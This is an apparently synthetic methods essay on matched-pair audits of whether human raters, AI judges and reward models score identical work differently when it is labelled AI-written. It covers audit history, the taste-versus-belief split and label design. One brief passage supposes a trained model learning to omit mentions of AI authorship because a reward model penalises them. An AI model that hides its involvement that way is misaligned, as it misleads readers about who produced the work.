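# Matched-pair audits for double standards toward work attributed to AI

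## Where matched-pair audits come from and who evaluates AI work

A matched-pair audit tests whether the named source of a piece of work changes the score it receives. Evaluators see identical work under two different bylines, and the researcher compares the scores. Social scientists developed the method to detect discrimination against people, mainly in housing and hiring. It can also show whether evaluators treat work differently when they believe an AI system produced it.

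Suppose a teacher reads a short written answer explaining why ice floats and scores it from 1 to 7 for correctness and clarity. The answer is labeled "Written by a human", and the teacher gives it a 6. The teacher later reads the identical answer labeled "Written by an AI" and gives it a 5. An attribution label is a statement, true or false, of who or what produced the work. The two presentations of the answer form a matched pair. The attribution effect is the score under the AI label minus the score under the human label, which here is −1. A negative value means a penalty for AI.

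One pair is weak evidence, because people often score the same thing differently from one day to the next, and the teacher might have given a 5 on a second reading under any label. With 200 such answers, these random differences begin to average out. If a steady gap remains, the teacher may be holding AI to a stricter criterion (a double standard) or making a reasonable guess about something the page doesn't show, such as whether anyone checked the facts.

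### Three kinds of evaluator

The teacher is a human rater, as is an editor, a participant in an online survey, or a contractor whom an AI company pays to compare chatbot responses. Human ratings determine grades and what gets published. AI developers also use them as training data and as the standard for judging automatic scoring.

An AI judge is a language model prompted to score work or to choose between two pieces of work. Developers use AI judges when there is more output than people can read, for instance to rank competing models or to pick out good examples for training. The label is a few words in the judge's prompt, so an auditor can easily change it and run the whole set again.

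A reward model is trained on preference comparisons to score a response with a single number. Developers use these scores to train another model, making higher-scoring responses more likely. Students and authors usually never see the scores. If a reward model gave lower scores to text that mentions an AI author, the model being trained might learn to leave such mentions out.

These evaluators can also pass on their biases, because reward models learn from preference comparisons made by human raters or AI judges. A penalty that begins with a few hundred raters could end up in a system with millions of users, but only if the comparisons contained some sign of who wrote what. This is one reason to audit each kind of evaluator separately.

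### From paired testers to paper applicants

The first audits used human testers. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) traces the earliest published account of a housing audit to tests that a civil rights committee in East Manhattan ran in 1953 and 1954. A Black person or couple would visit a real estate broker and ask about apartments of a certain type. A white tester then made the same request at the same office. The committee tested 27 firms and found discrimination in 22 cases.

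Researchers later turned this into a standard procedure. They draw a random sample of advertised homes and assign each one to a pair of testers, one white and one from a minority group. They give both testers similar incomes and household details to report, chosen to suit the home. The testers contact the agent separately, usually in random order. Without talking to each other, they each write down what the agent said and offered.

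Gaddis (2018) recounts in *Audit Studies* that W. W. Daniel's research team adopted the approach in England in the late 1960s because it doubted that interviews alone would give a true picture of racial discrimination. The team's white English, white immigrant and Black testers applied for housing, jobs and services, and the results helped bring about the Race Relations Act of 1968. The first large American study came in 1977, when the federal housing department commissioned 3,264 audits across 40 metropolitan areas. Hiring audits followed in 1989 and 1990, when the Urban Institute, a research organisation, ran two studies. One sent matched pairs of Hispanic and white applicants after almost 300 entry-level jobs in Chicago and San Diego, and the other sent matched pairs of Black and white applicants after nearly 450 in Chicago and Washington. In both studies, the white applicants received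 more interviews and offers.

*Field Experiments on Discrimination* (Bertrand and Duflo, 2016) sets out the objections to using human testers that the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised in the 1990s. Organisers could match testers on height, dress and dialect and train them for days, but they couldn't remove every difference an employer might notice. Many testers also knew the study's purpose and could have unintentionally steered an interview toward the expected result. Oh and Yinger concede that, because nobody can assign race to a tester at random, some unmatched trait might explain a difference in treatment, though they consider this unlikely in a well-managed study.

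Correspondence studies avoided the problem by removing the tester. In 1969 two British researchers, Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke, sent 256 written applications to 128 employers' advertisements for white-collar jobs, taking care that the handwriting did not favour one group. The study that made the method famous came 35 years later. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. Half had names that sound white to American employers, such as Emily Walsh, and half had names that sound African-American, such as Lakisha Washington. The résumés with white-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks.

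Researchers can assign names to written applications at random, and employers have no accent or manner to react to. But Bertrand and Duflo point out that a fictitious applicant can never reach the interview or the wage negotiation, so most of these studies record only whether the employer called back. Such yes-or-no outcomes also mislead when employers believe that one group varies more in quality than another. An audit of written answers avoids part of these limitations, because evaluators judge the answer itself and a 1-to-7 score holds more information than a callback.

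Matched-pair audits of work attributed to AI still face the problem of what a label conveys to evaluators. Gaddis notes that after the Boston and Chicago study, more researchers borrowed its names than used any other set, and more than ten years passed before anyone seriously examined what those names conveyed to employers. Researchers could just as easily copy the label "Written by an AI" from one experiment to the next without checking what it conveys.

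### John T. McKay and Joan T. McKay

The closest ancestor of an AI-label audit is a study of written work rather than jobs or housing, Goldberg's *Are Women Prejudiced Against Women?* (1968). Goldberg had 40 women students read six professional articles, each cut to about 1,500 words. The articles came from law, city planning, linguistics, art history, education and dietetics, fields chosen partly from an earlier group of 100 students' ratings of how male or female various occupations seemed. An article credited to John T. McKay in one set of booklets was credited to Joan T. McKay in the other. Every booklet held three articles "by men" and three "by women", and the instructions didn't mention sex. After each article the students answered nine questions on topics such as its value, its persuasiveness and the author's competence, using a scale from 1 (highly favourable) to 5 (highly unfavourable).

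Nine questions on each of six articles made 54 comparisons. Forty-four favoured the male name, seven favoured the female name and three were ties. Goldberg concluded that the students were prejudiced against professional women, even in fields the students associated with women.

The scores themselves are less lopsided than that count. The gap was widest in law, where totals over the nine questions averaged 21.2 for John and 25.6 for Joan, a difference of about half a point per question. The gaps in city planning and linguistics were nearly as wide. In education and dietetics the difference was only about a sixth of a point per question and was not statistically significant, and in art history Joan did very slightly better. The 54 comparisons are also not independent. The same 40 students answered all nine questions about each article, and a reader who disliked an article would probably have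 marked it down on most of them, so 44 out of 54 is weaker evidence than it looks. Each field was also represented by a single article, so the effect of law as a field can't be separated from the effect of that one law article.

Fifteen years later, Paludi and Bauer (1983), in *Goldberg Revisited*, gave 360 students, half of them men, one article each under the name John T., Joan T. or J. T. McKay. On a five-point scale where lower is better, average ratings ranged from about 2.1 for John to 3.0 for Joan, and Paludi and Bauer interpreted this as a preference for the male author. That is hard to reconcile with their statistical test, which showed no significant overall difference between the three names, only differences that depended on the reader's sex and the article's field.

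Readers who saw only the author's initials inferred the author's sex from the content. When the researchers asked them afterwards who J. T. was, at least nine in ten readers of the politics article said a man, and 85 percent of those who read the article on the psychology of women said a woman. People who read unlabelled text today may likewise guess whether an AI wrote it, so a blind condition, in which the researcher shows no label, does not guarantee that readers have no belief about the author.

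By the end of the 1980s there were enough experiments of this type for a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies. Swim, Borgida and colleagues (1989), in *Joan McKay Versus John McKay*, found that the average difference between ratings of men and ratings of women was negligible, even when they allowed for the rater's sex and the year of publication. The size of the effect varied from study to study. They also noted that writers still often cited the 1968 experiment as proof of bias against women, although replications had been inconclusive. Top (1991), in *Sex bias in the evaluation of performance*, reviewed the published experiments on art, articles, essays and poetry and concluded that the bias was more limited and more complicated than researchers had first suspected, and that it seemed to depend on the work, its supposed author and the judges.

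Research on AI labels is young enough to repeat this history. A small experiment with a large gap makes a good story, so people may keep citing it long after larger studies have found a smaller one. An experiment with forty raters and six texts is worth repeating with more texts and different raters, but it is too small to fix the size of an effect or to establish one for evaluators in general. A result from one setting, about one kind of label, also may not carry over to another. The résumé studies, too, changed only a name on a document, but they found a large racial gap in callbacks, while the pooled gender gap in ratings of articles was close to zero.

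### Two scores for every item

Every experiment that puts two names on one document rests on the same piece of reasoning, and a little notation makes it exact. Number the answers from 1 to n, with n = 200 in the running example. Write Yᵢ(AI) for the score that answer i would get under the AI label and Yᵢ(human) for the score it would get under the human label. The attribution effect for that answer is

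dᵢ = Yᵢ(AI) − Yᵢ(human)

and the audit estimates the average over all the answers:

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

The quality of answer i contributes to both scores, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A good answer might get 7 and 6 and a poor one 3 and 2, but the difference is one point in both cases.

One of the two scores is often missing, because a human rater who has just read an answer under one label will recognise it under the other and so normally scores it only once. D can still be estimated if a coin toss decides which label each answer carries. The 100 or so answers under the AI label will then on average be as good as the rest, and the difference between the two group averages estimates D. Chance can still put a few more strong answers in one group, but the likely size of that imbalance shrinks as the number of answers grows. Goldberg's booklets presented every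 article under both names, to different readers, so the quality of the articles cancelled completely and only differences between the readers remained to balance.

D is an average, so effects in opposite directions can cancel out. Bertrand and Duflo describe a 1990s audit in which male and female students applied for jobs waiting tables in Philadelphia. High-price restaurants made 13 offers, 11 of them to men, while low-price restaurants made 10, 8 of them to women. Overall, men received 13 offers and women 10, which looks like a mild preference for men even though each group of restaurants strongly favored one sex. An AI label could likewise lower scores for poems and raise them for arithmetic, leaving D near zero.

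It may seem simpler to collect real AI work and real human work, each honestly labelled, and compare the scores. That comparison mixes two quantities:

observed gap = effect of the label on the AI work + difference in quality between the AI work and the human work

Here "quality" means the score each body of work would get under the human label. Suppose the AI-written answers would average 5.5 under that label, the human-written ones would average 5.0, and the AI label lowers a score by half a point. If every answer is labeled correctly, both groups average 5.0, and the comparison shows no gap even though the label lowered every AI answer's score. If the AI answers were weaker and the label had no effect, the same comparison would show a gap that looks like prejudice.

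Statistical adjustment doesn't fix the comparison. Early researchers on wage discrimination put every available measure of productivity into a regression and attributed the remaining gap to bias. But an employer sees things about a worker that the data leave out, and Bertrand and Duflo call trying to record everything the decision-maker observes "a hopeless task". A reader likewise responds to tone, structure and small mistakes that no list of text measurements fully captures.

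Their other objection is that people change their behavior when they expect discrimination. Minority workers may move into industries that treat them fairly, and a comparison within those industries would then find no gap. Writers who expect a penalty for using AI can avoid it more simply, by not disclosing that they used it. Work openly labeled as AI would then be an unrepresentative sample of AI work.

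## Deciding what would count as a double standard

Suppose the audit finds that the 200 written answers averaged 0.6 points less under the AI label than under the human label, a gap too large to be chance. This attribution effect does not yet prove a double standard, because teachers can produce the same effect for different reasons. One teacher may have marked answers down because she dislikes AI, and another because she has often found invented facts in AI-written homework and had no time to check these answers for them.

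### Dislike and inference

Economists face the same ambiguity in hiring, and Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, puts it into an equation. An employer in Neumark's model adds up the qualities listed on a résumé and an estimate of the qualities it leaves out, then possibly subtracts a penalty for race. Matched résumés list the same qualities, so these cancel. In the terms of an AI-label audit, what remains is

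D = γ + E(AI) − E(human)

D is the attribution effect, and γ (gamma) is any penalty that evaluators would apply to AI work even if they believed it was as good as human work in every respect. E(AI) and E(human) are the points on the scoring scale that evaluators expect the work to merit, under each label, for qualities they can't see on the page.

Economists call a penalty on equally good work taste-based discrimination, an idea from Gary Becker's work in the 1950s. In Becker's account, an employer dislikes dealing with a group and treats its members worse for that reason. In statistical discrimination, the employer may have no such dislike but lacks information about an individual, so relies on a belief about the group's average.

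As a hypothetical example of how the two combine, suppose a teacher takes off three points whenever she finds an invented fact, but can't look up every claim. She believes that one in 20 human answers of this kind contains an invented fact she has missed, and that one in five AI answers does. So she thinks that, on average, a human answer deserves 0.15 points less than it seems to, and an AI answer 0.60 points less. The difference, −0.45, is her inference from the label. If her attribution effect is −0.60, the remaining −0.15 is dislike.

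Hiring researchers can often report the total without splitting it. Neumark notes that American law bars employers from making assumptions about race or sex differences in traits they can't observe, so both parts count as illegal discrimination. Teachers and editors have no comparable rule for what they may infer from knowing that an AI wrote something, so the auditor has to decide, and should do so before seeing any scores.

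Neumark also argues that the more a résumé contains, the less employers need to guess. The same should hold for written work, but with an exception similar to one Neumark raises about age. If researchers give a 60-year-old and a 30-year-old the same few years of experience, employers are likely to wonder what the older applicant did with the rest of the time. Readers can also judge the same words differently because they expect different things from an AI than from a person. A teacher who expects AI prose to be fluent might reward a smooth paragraph from a student but not from a chatbot.

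### When the inference is wrong

An inference can also rest on a false belief. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) shows that researchers who overlook this will mistake false beliefs for prejudice. The teacher in the earlier example thinks that one AI answer in five hides an invented fact. If the real figure is one in ten, an accurate belief would have lowered her scores by only 0.15 points. Her −0.60 then has three parts: −0.15 from dislike, −0.15 from an accurate inference and −0.30 from her mistake. A researcher who knew the real error rates, and assumed that the teacher knew them too, would estimate her dislike at −0.45, three times its true size.

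Bohren and colleagues produced this confusion in an experiment. Some participants acted as workers and answered a series of questions. Others acted as employers. They looked at 20 workers' profiles, which listed country, gender, age and trivia such as favourite drinks, and stated the highest wage they would pay each worker. They offered Americans less than Indians. The Americans had done slightly better on the questions, though the difference was not statistically significant, so the low offers looked like prejudice. But when asked to estimate the scores, the employers guessed that the Americans had done much worse. This mistake explained most of the wage gap.

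Few studies check for such mistakes. Bohren and colleagues found 105 empirical papers on discrimination in ten leading economics journals from 1990 to 2018. Sixty-five discussed whether the cause was taste or belief, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were accurate. Auditors can't identify the cause from the scores alone, since endless combinations of dislike, accurate belief and error add up to −0.60. They need more evidence, which they could get by, for example, asking evaluators what they believe or giving them correct figures.

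Beliefs about AI are especially likely to be out of date. Someone who learned to distrust chatbots in 2023 may still assume the error rate of a system nobody uses any more. "AI" also covers many systems that differ in how often they make things up.

Researchers should judge an evaluator's expectations about hidden mistakes against similar-looking work that honestly carries each label. Within an audit, both presentations of an answer contain the same hidden mistakes, so an evaluator who expects more of them under the AI label is always wrong about that pair, but only because the researcher put a false label on one of them. If AI answers like these really contain twice as many invented facts, a teacher who allows for that is behaving sensibly, even though the audit has misled her.

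A mistaken belief is not in itself a double standard, because the teacher is applying one criterion to everybody and has her facts wrong. The belief comes closer to a double standard when no evidence could change it. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2026) makes a related argument about how people dismiss AI systems' reports about their own inner states. People who discount a statement because of the kind of speaker, and ignore its features, may happen to be right, but their habit can't adjust when the speakers change. Petruzella asks only for a fair evaluation, which may well end in disbelief. A teacher who takes a point off every AI answer, including those she has checked, has stopped using the label as evidence about the answer.

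### What a label conveys besides authorship

The split into dislike and inference assumes that the auditor knows which beliefs the label changes. Political scientists had trouble with the same assumption when they used descriptions of imaginary countries. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) re-examined a well-known experiment on whether citizens of democracies are reluctant to attack other democracies. People read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support using force against it. Some were told the country was a democracy, and others were told it was not. Those who read "a democracy" may also have imagined a rich European ally and been reluctant to attack it for that reason.

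Dafoe and colleagues call the assumption that this doesn't happen information equivalence. If B stands for a person's beliefs about the background of a scenario, the assumption is

B(with the label) = B(without the label)

for every person in the experiment. When it fails, a difference in answers no longer measures the effect of the one belief the researcher set out to change.

Dafoe and colleagues tested the assumption by asking 3,080 Americans about ten background features of the country, including its region, wealth, religion, oil reserves and trade with the United States. The questions asked about the country as it was ten years earlier, so that people wouldn't treat these features as results of democracy. In the basic version of the experiment, calling the country a democracy shifted beliefs about all ten. The shifts followed real-world patterns, with people thinking the democracy was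 richer and more likely to be an American ally. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that readers update their beliefs about anything that usually goes together with what they have just read about. They also reviewed other scenario experiments and found that researchers showed any awareness of the problem in only 14 percent of them.

"AI-generated" is at least as loaded as "a democracy". It suggests that the work took little effort. *Know Your Author* (2026), an experiment on labels for short fiction, draws on earlier research showing that people judge a work's quality partly by the time and labour that seem to have gone into it. The label could therefore lower a rating even if the reader has no hostility to AI. Readers may also suspect invented facts or sources, as the teacher did.

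Readers may also conclude that nobody stands behind the work. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had AI models review 150 real conference papers, varying only the section in which authors state how they used AI. The most extreme version, in which AI did everything, was also the only statement of AI use in which the authors didn't take responsibility for the content. Leysen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which part of the wording lowered the ratings.

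*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), a theoretical model of online platforms, combines concerns about authenticity, bias and accountability into a single number. Viewers value labelled content at a fraction f of its quality, between 0 and 1, that varies by viewer. This is useful for predicting whether creators will disclose their use of AI, but not for judging whether viewers are being fair, because f does not distinguish a viewer who resents AI from one who wants an author to hold responsible.

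Some things the label suggests are consequences of AI authorship, such as speed or a tendency to invent sources. Others concern the circumstances in which people use AI. For example, a teacher may suppose that the students who hand in AI-written answers are the ones who didn't understand the lesson. The difference matters because the most effective remedy that Dafoe and colleagues tried reduces only assumptions about circumstances. In their story, an officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president survives and the country stays democratic, and in the other the president dies and the army takes over. Since luck decided the outcome, readers had little reason to imagine two different kinds of country, and most of the differences in their background beliefs shrank sharply.

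A school could do something similar by telling teachers that it chose at random which students wrote their own answers and which gave the question to a chatbot. The teachers could then not infer that the AI answers came from weaker students. They could still infer that each one took a chatbot two seconds, because that is true whichever student uses it.

Adding facts to the description also helps with consequences, but only those the facts cover. When Dafoe and colleagues described the country's trade and alliances, beliefs about those features became more alike, but beliefs about religion and oil still differed. Telling people to consider the scenario in the abstract did almost nothing. Dafoe and colleagues found the same limits when they repeated an experiment on welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya. Adding an assessment of each applicant's quality as a worker made beliefs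 about the two women more alike, but people still made different guesses about their childhood poverty and future children. The researchers therefore warn against treating the remaining gap as definite proof of racial hostility. An auditor who adds "a teacher has checked every fact" to both labels should be equally careful about attributing any remaining gap to a dislike of AI.

### A proof, a poem, a letter of condolence and a paper

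Whether an inference from the label is legitimate depends on what the evaluator is scoring and how much she has checked. If a mathematician has checked every line of a proof and is scoring correctness, the author's identity adds nothing, because whether a step follows doesn't depend on who wrote it. E(AI) and E(human) are then equal, so all of any attribution effect would be unjustified, in either direction. If she has only skimmed the proof, the label may be evidence about the lines she skipped. The label also matters if the proof is a student's homework and the grade is meant to reflect what the student can do. An AI-written proof might then deserve no marks, even if it is correct.

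Whether a lower score for a poem labeled as AI-written reflects a double standard depends largely on what judges were asked. The label should make no difference to scores for rhythm and imagery, because all the evidence is on the page. Originality is a harder case because it concerns how the poem relates to other poems, and a judge might reasonably suspect that an AI system reassembled lines from its training data. If judges are asked how much they enjoyed the poem, a lower score may simply be a true report. Readers who like to feel that another person is speaking to them will enjoy the poem less when they learn that no person was. They may be missing out, but they aren't applying a standard, so their lower scores aren't evidence of a double standard. An audit that measures only enjoyment can therefore find an AI penalty without showing that anyone judged unfairly.

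Authorship can be most of what matters in a letter of condolence, because the bereaved person wants evidence that a friend sat down and thought about them. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six studies, with nearly 4,000 participants in the United Kingdom, on how people see those who hand tasks to AI. Participants often saw them more negatively than people who did the work themselves, especially when the task was personal, such as writing an apology or wedding vows. These are judgements of the sender, so an audit of letters would have to say whether it is scoring the sender's care or the text's tact and clarity. Authorship is part of the criterion only if the audit is scoring care.

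Even then, a double standard is possible. People have long copied condolences from etiquette books or asked a more eloquent relative to write them. If a reader forgives the relative's help but resents the chatbot's, and the sender made equally little effort both times, effort can't explain the difference. An auditor could test this by adding a third label, "written by a relative on the sender's behalf".

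The hardest of the four is a scientific paper whose experiments the reviewer can't rerun. The reviewer has to trust much of what it reports, including that the experiments happened. If AI systems are more likely than people to report results they never obtained, the label is evidence about whether the findings are true, but not about whether the argument is clear or the question important. A single overall rating combines these judgments, so a drop in that rating can't show whether the reviewer doubted the data or thought less of everything.

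### Doubt as a reason to check

The case for unequal treatment is strongest for work like that paper. Evaluators can rarely verify everything, and it would be odd to make them ignore evidence about the parts they can't verify. AI work may also need different checks from human work. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that people's mistakes tend to cluster. Someone who gets calculus wrong will often admit to not knowing calculus, so a reader learns where to be careful. They argue that the language models of early 2025 spread their errors more evenly across topics and gave no sign of ignorance. If an author makes mistakes in that way, a fluent and mostly correct answer is weaker evidence that its remaining sentences are correct.

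This claim is about particular systems at a particular time, and it would need new evidence to apply to the systems evaluators see now. It also doesn't establish how large an allowance should be, because errors that are harder to predict are not necessarily more frequent, and a teacher scoring correctness needs to know how many errors there are.

Some of Leysen and colleagues' AI reviewers rated a paper lower when its authors stated that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, even though the authors said they had reviewed each step. Leysen and colleagues argue that lowering a rating for the disclosure alone is a bias, because a reviewer with reasonable doubts should examine the evidence more closely, and these reviewers checked neither code nor data. They ask whether a reviewer should also mark a paper down because a master's student, not the lead researcher, collected the data.

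The reply is convincing when the work can be checked. If a teacher can look up a suspicious date in a minute, she has little excuse for taking off a point on suspicion, and once she finds that the date is correct, her doubt about it should no longer affect the score. The reply is weaker when nobody can check. A reviewer with two hours and no access to the data must still give a score, and if it is meant to reflect how likely the findings are to be true, a well-founded doubt should lower it. The comparison with the master's student doesn't remove this difficulty, because reviewers tolerate inexperienced data collectors partly on the assumption that a supervisor would catch serious mistakes, which may not hold for an AI agent.

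Changing the evaluation form would remove some of the conflict. With separate scores for the quality of the work as presented and for confidence that the reported facts are true, evaluators can express doubt without lowering everything else. If the AI label changes only the confidence score, the result is at least consistent with evaluators treating the label as evidence about accuracy. If it also changes the clarity score, worries about invented data can't easily justify that change, although distrust of the facts may have affected how clear the work seemed.

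### Do algorithms owe more explanation than people?

Philosophers have argued over a similar question about machines that make decisions. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) object to demands that algorithms reveal their inner workings when people who make the same decisions don't have to. A judge or a loan officer can give reasons, but these are often constructed afterwards and may not match what produced the decision, and nobody expects them to explain it at the level of neurons. Zerilli and colleagues therefore want both people and algorithms to be held to the same standard, which is to give reasons that the affected person can understand. For an algorithm that estimates the risk of a car accident, it might be enough to know that the driver's inexperience and frequent night trips raised the estimate.

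Reasons of this kind are sometimes not enough. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed and killed 189 people after faulty readings from one sensor led the aircraft's automated stability system to push the nose down. In a sense, the system "believed" the nose was too high, but engineers who want to prevent another crash need to know that the design relied on a single sensor. Software is much easier to inspect and change than a brain, so a rule that every decision should be as transparent as is practical would demand more from algorithms than from people, while applying the same principle to both. The rule would also fit the fact that designers choose how an algorithm works and are responsible for that choice.

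In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that people are as opaque as algorithms, but argues that the cases still differ. The hidden processes behind human decisions are much the same from person to person, and we know roughly what they lead to from long experience. AI systems differ widely, change fast and may reach decisions that no human would consider. Hill adds that we shouldn't entrust decisions to a new kind of human who was equally varied and unpredictable either. On this view, asking for more transparency from AI is not a double standard, because the reason for asking is unpredictability, and the same demand would apply to anyone equally unpredictable.

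Hill's argument is about whom to trust with future decisions, while an audit is about how finished work is scored. An author's unpredictability is a good reason to read a proof carefully, but not to call it less correct once it has been checked. Hill's imaginary humans still suggest a useful test, in which the auditor replaces the AI with a person who has the feature that supposedly justifies the lower score. If the complaint is that nobody verified the facts, the auditor can compare "Written by an AI, facts not checked" with "Written by a student, facts not checked". If the AI version still scores lower, the lack of checking can't be the whole explanation.

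### The sentence to write before starting

The distinction between dislike and belief fits human raters best. A researcher can ask a teacher how often she thinks AI answers contain invented facts. An AI judge will give a figure if prompted, but that figure may not have affected its scores. A reward model outputs only a number, so a researcher can't question it about its beliefs. For all three kinds of evaluator, the auditor can still ask whether the label provides information about the criterion that the work itself doesn't. If it provides none, an attribution effect is unjustified, whatever its cause.

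Before scoring begins, the auditor should define a double standard in one sentence that names the evaluators, the work, the criterion and the effect that would be unjustified. "We will test whether teachers are biased against AI" omits most of these details, and almost any result could later seem to confirm it. The running example has two criteria, so it needs two sentences. Clarity depends only on what is on the page, so its sentence is short: "Teachers will score 200 written answers from 1 to 7 for clarity, and any average difference between the AI label and the human label would be unjustified."

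Correctness partly depends on facts that a teacher may not be able to verify, so the auditor has to supply the missing information or accept that some difference in scores may be reasonable. An auditor who supplies it could write: "Teachers will score the same 200 answers for correctness from 1 to 7, with the same complete fact-check attached under both labels, and any remaining average difference would be unjustified."

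## Preparing the items and wording the labels

After defining the double standard, the auditor prepares the 200 answers and writes their labels. Careless choices at this stage can create or hide an attribution effect.

### One text at a time, or two side by side

In the simplest layout, an evaluator scores one answer at a time, labeled as the work of either a person or an AI. In the other basic layout, the evaluator sees two texts together, one by a person and one by an AI, and judges which is better or by how much. The texts carry their true labels in the correct-label condition and each other's labels in the swapped-label condition. Haverals and Martin (2026) used this layout in *The Human-Authorship Halo* to compare passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles.

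Swapping the labels separates their effect from the difference in quality. Let Q be the number of points by which the AI text would beat the human text if both had the same label. Let D be the attribution effect, and assume it is the same for both texts. The AI text's lead is then

lead with correct labels = Q + D

lead with swapped labels = Q − D

Subtracting the second line from the first and halving the result gives D. Suppose the AI text is 0.3 points better and the AI label lowers a text's score by 0.5 points. The AI text then scores 0.2 points lower than the human text with correct labels and 0.8 points higher with swapped labels. This 1-point swing is twice the attribution effect because swapping changes both labels. Anyone who compares the swing with a result from single texts will think the bias is twice as large as it is.

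If evaluators only choose a winner, the two texts also need to be close in quality. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small AI judges compare a language model's summaries with those of older programs that extract sentences. The judges preferred the language model's summary in at least 97% of comparisons, so labels could change almost none of the results. Using identical texts also failed, because the judges nearly always declared a tie. Tapwal and colleagues therefore had one language model write two paraphrases of each summary and labeled those.

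Evaluators who see both labels may also give them more weight. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines by 1.9 percentage points among people who saw only one kind of label and by 3.63 points among people who saw both. The teachers in the running example score one answer at a time, which also suits a scale from 1 to 7.

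### Crossing the true source with the stated source

A fuller audit includes both human-written and AI-written answers and presents each kind under both labels. An audit that uses only AI-written answers can't show whether the label has the same effect on human work.

Altay and Gilardi used a version of this layout in 2023. Nearly 2,000 Americans each saw 16 headlines, some original and some written by ChatGPT for the same stories. Participants rated either how accurate the headlines were or how likely they would be to share them, on a scale from 1 to 6. Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered the accuracy ratings of ChatGPT's versions by 0.21 points. Comparing only labeled AI headlines with unlabeled human ones would have shown a gap of about 0.02 and made the label seem harmless.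 But some participants also saw the AI label on human-written headlines, and it lowered those ratings by about as much.

An item's true source can affect its ratings more than its label does. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports that people rated AI-written relationship advice above human-written advice even when the labels were reversed.

Putting both labels on both human-written and AI-written answers also shows whether a label works only on text that fits it. A teacher may not believe "Written by a human" above an answer that sounds like a chatbot, and the attribution effect would then be smaller for AI-written answers than for human-written ones. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by having AI judges score selections of story ingredients, which have no prose style.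 An audit of written answers can't do the same, because they always have a style.

The auditor can at least measure how much each answer sounds like AI by asking separate readers to guess the source of the unlabeled text. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) did this with AI-generated portraits before testing any labels. Online participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they believed AI had helped make each portrait. The researchers calculated that about 40 ratings per portrait would estimate its average to within 6 points. At that rate, 200 answers would need 8,000 guesses, or 40 from each of 200 readers.

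### Choosing and cleaning the answers

For the running example, the auditor picks 100 school science questions and collects two answers of similar length to each, one from a person and one from an AI. Science questions are useful here because their answers rarely change. By contrast, six of Altay and Gilardi's 16 headlines were out of date by the time they ran a second experiment, about half a year after the first.

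The answers should range from poor to very good. If nearly all of them deserve a 7, a label that makes teachers more generous can't raise the scores any further. The audit could also miss an effect that appears only when answers have flaws to forgive.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found that an AI label lowered ratings of comments containing a fallacy but not of sound comments. They asked 505 Americans to rate, from 1 to 5, the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as treating tradition as proof. Each participant saw all the comments under the same label or with no label. Comments with a fallacy averaged 3.35 under the human label and 2.53 under the AI label. Sound comments averaged 3.77 under the human label and 3.81 under the AI label, so an audit of sound comments alone would have found no double standard.

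The auditor draws 20 of the 100 questions at random and adds one factual error to both answers to each, such as the claim that ice floats because it is colder than water. For another 20 questions, the auditor scrambles the order of the explanation in both answers. This gives 40 answers with a factual error, 40 with a clarity problem and 120 unaltered. The fact-check attached to each answer lists any factual error, so teachers know about it whichever label the answer carries, and their scores show whether they forgive an error more readily when it is attributed to a person than to an AI. More planted errors would make this comparison more precise but the task less natural. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely encounter as many fallacies as their participants did.

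Well-known texts make poor items, because an evaluator who recognizes the author has reason to ignore a false label but not a true one. Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, famous since 1947, has this weakness. AI judges may recognize many more texts than people do. Tapwal and colleagues built a new collection of summaries because the judges had probably been trained on the standard test sets.

The auditor also has to remove phrases that reveal the source. Haverals and Martin deleted openings such as "Here is the rewritten version:" from GPT-4's output. Human answers contain revealing phrases too, such as "as we saw in class". In a few of the conference papers that Leysen and colleagues used, the AI reviewers detected passages that didn't match the statement of AI use the researchers had inserted. The auditor should finish this cleaning before assigning any labels, so that each answer's text is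 identical under both labels.

### Two labels that differ in one respect

Haverals and Martin first labeled their passages "AI-generated, written by GPT-4" and "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)". Besides distinguishing AI from human work, these labels contrast a commercial product with a celebrated author and "generated" with "written". A preference for the second label could therefore be a preference for people, for famous writers or for a warmer verb. They noticed this problem and repeated the test on AI judges with other wordings, including the symmetric pair "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

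Naming a model in a label brings in that model's reputation, so a general audit should leave the name out. An auditor who wants to study a particular model can compare labels that name it with labels that name other models.

Even a plain label saying that a human wrote the text can improve a reader's opinion of the author. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), a participant who learned that a report was entirely human-written described its author as intelligent, capable and sincere. The study compares the effect to the premium on goods marketed as "handmade".

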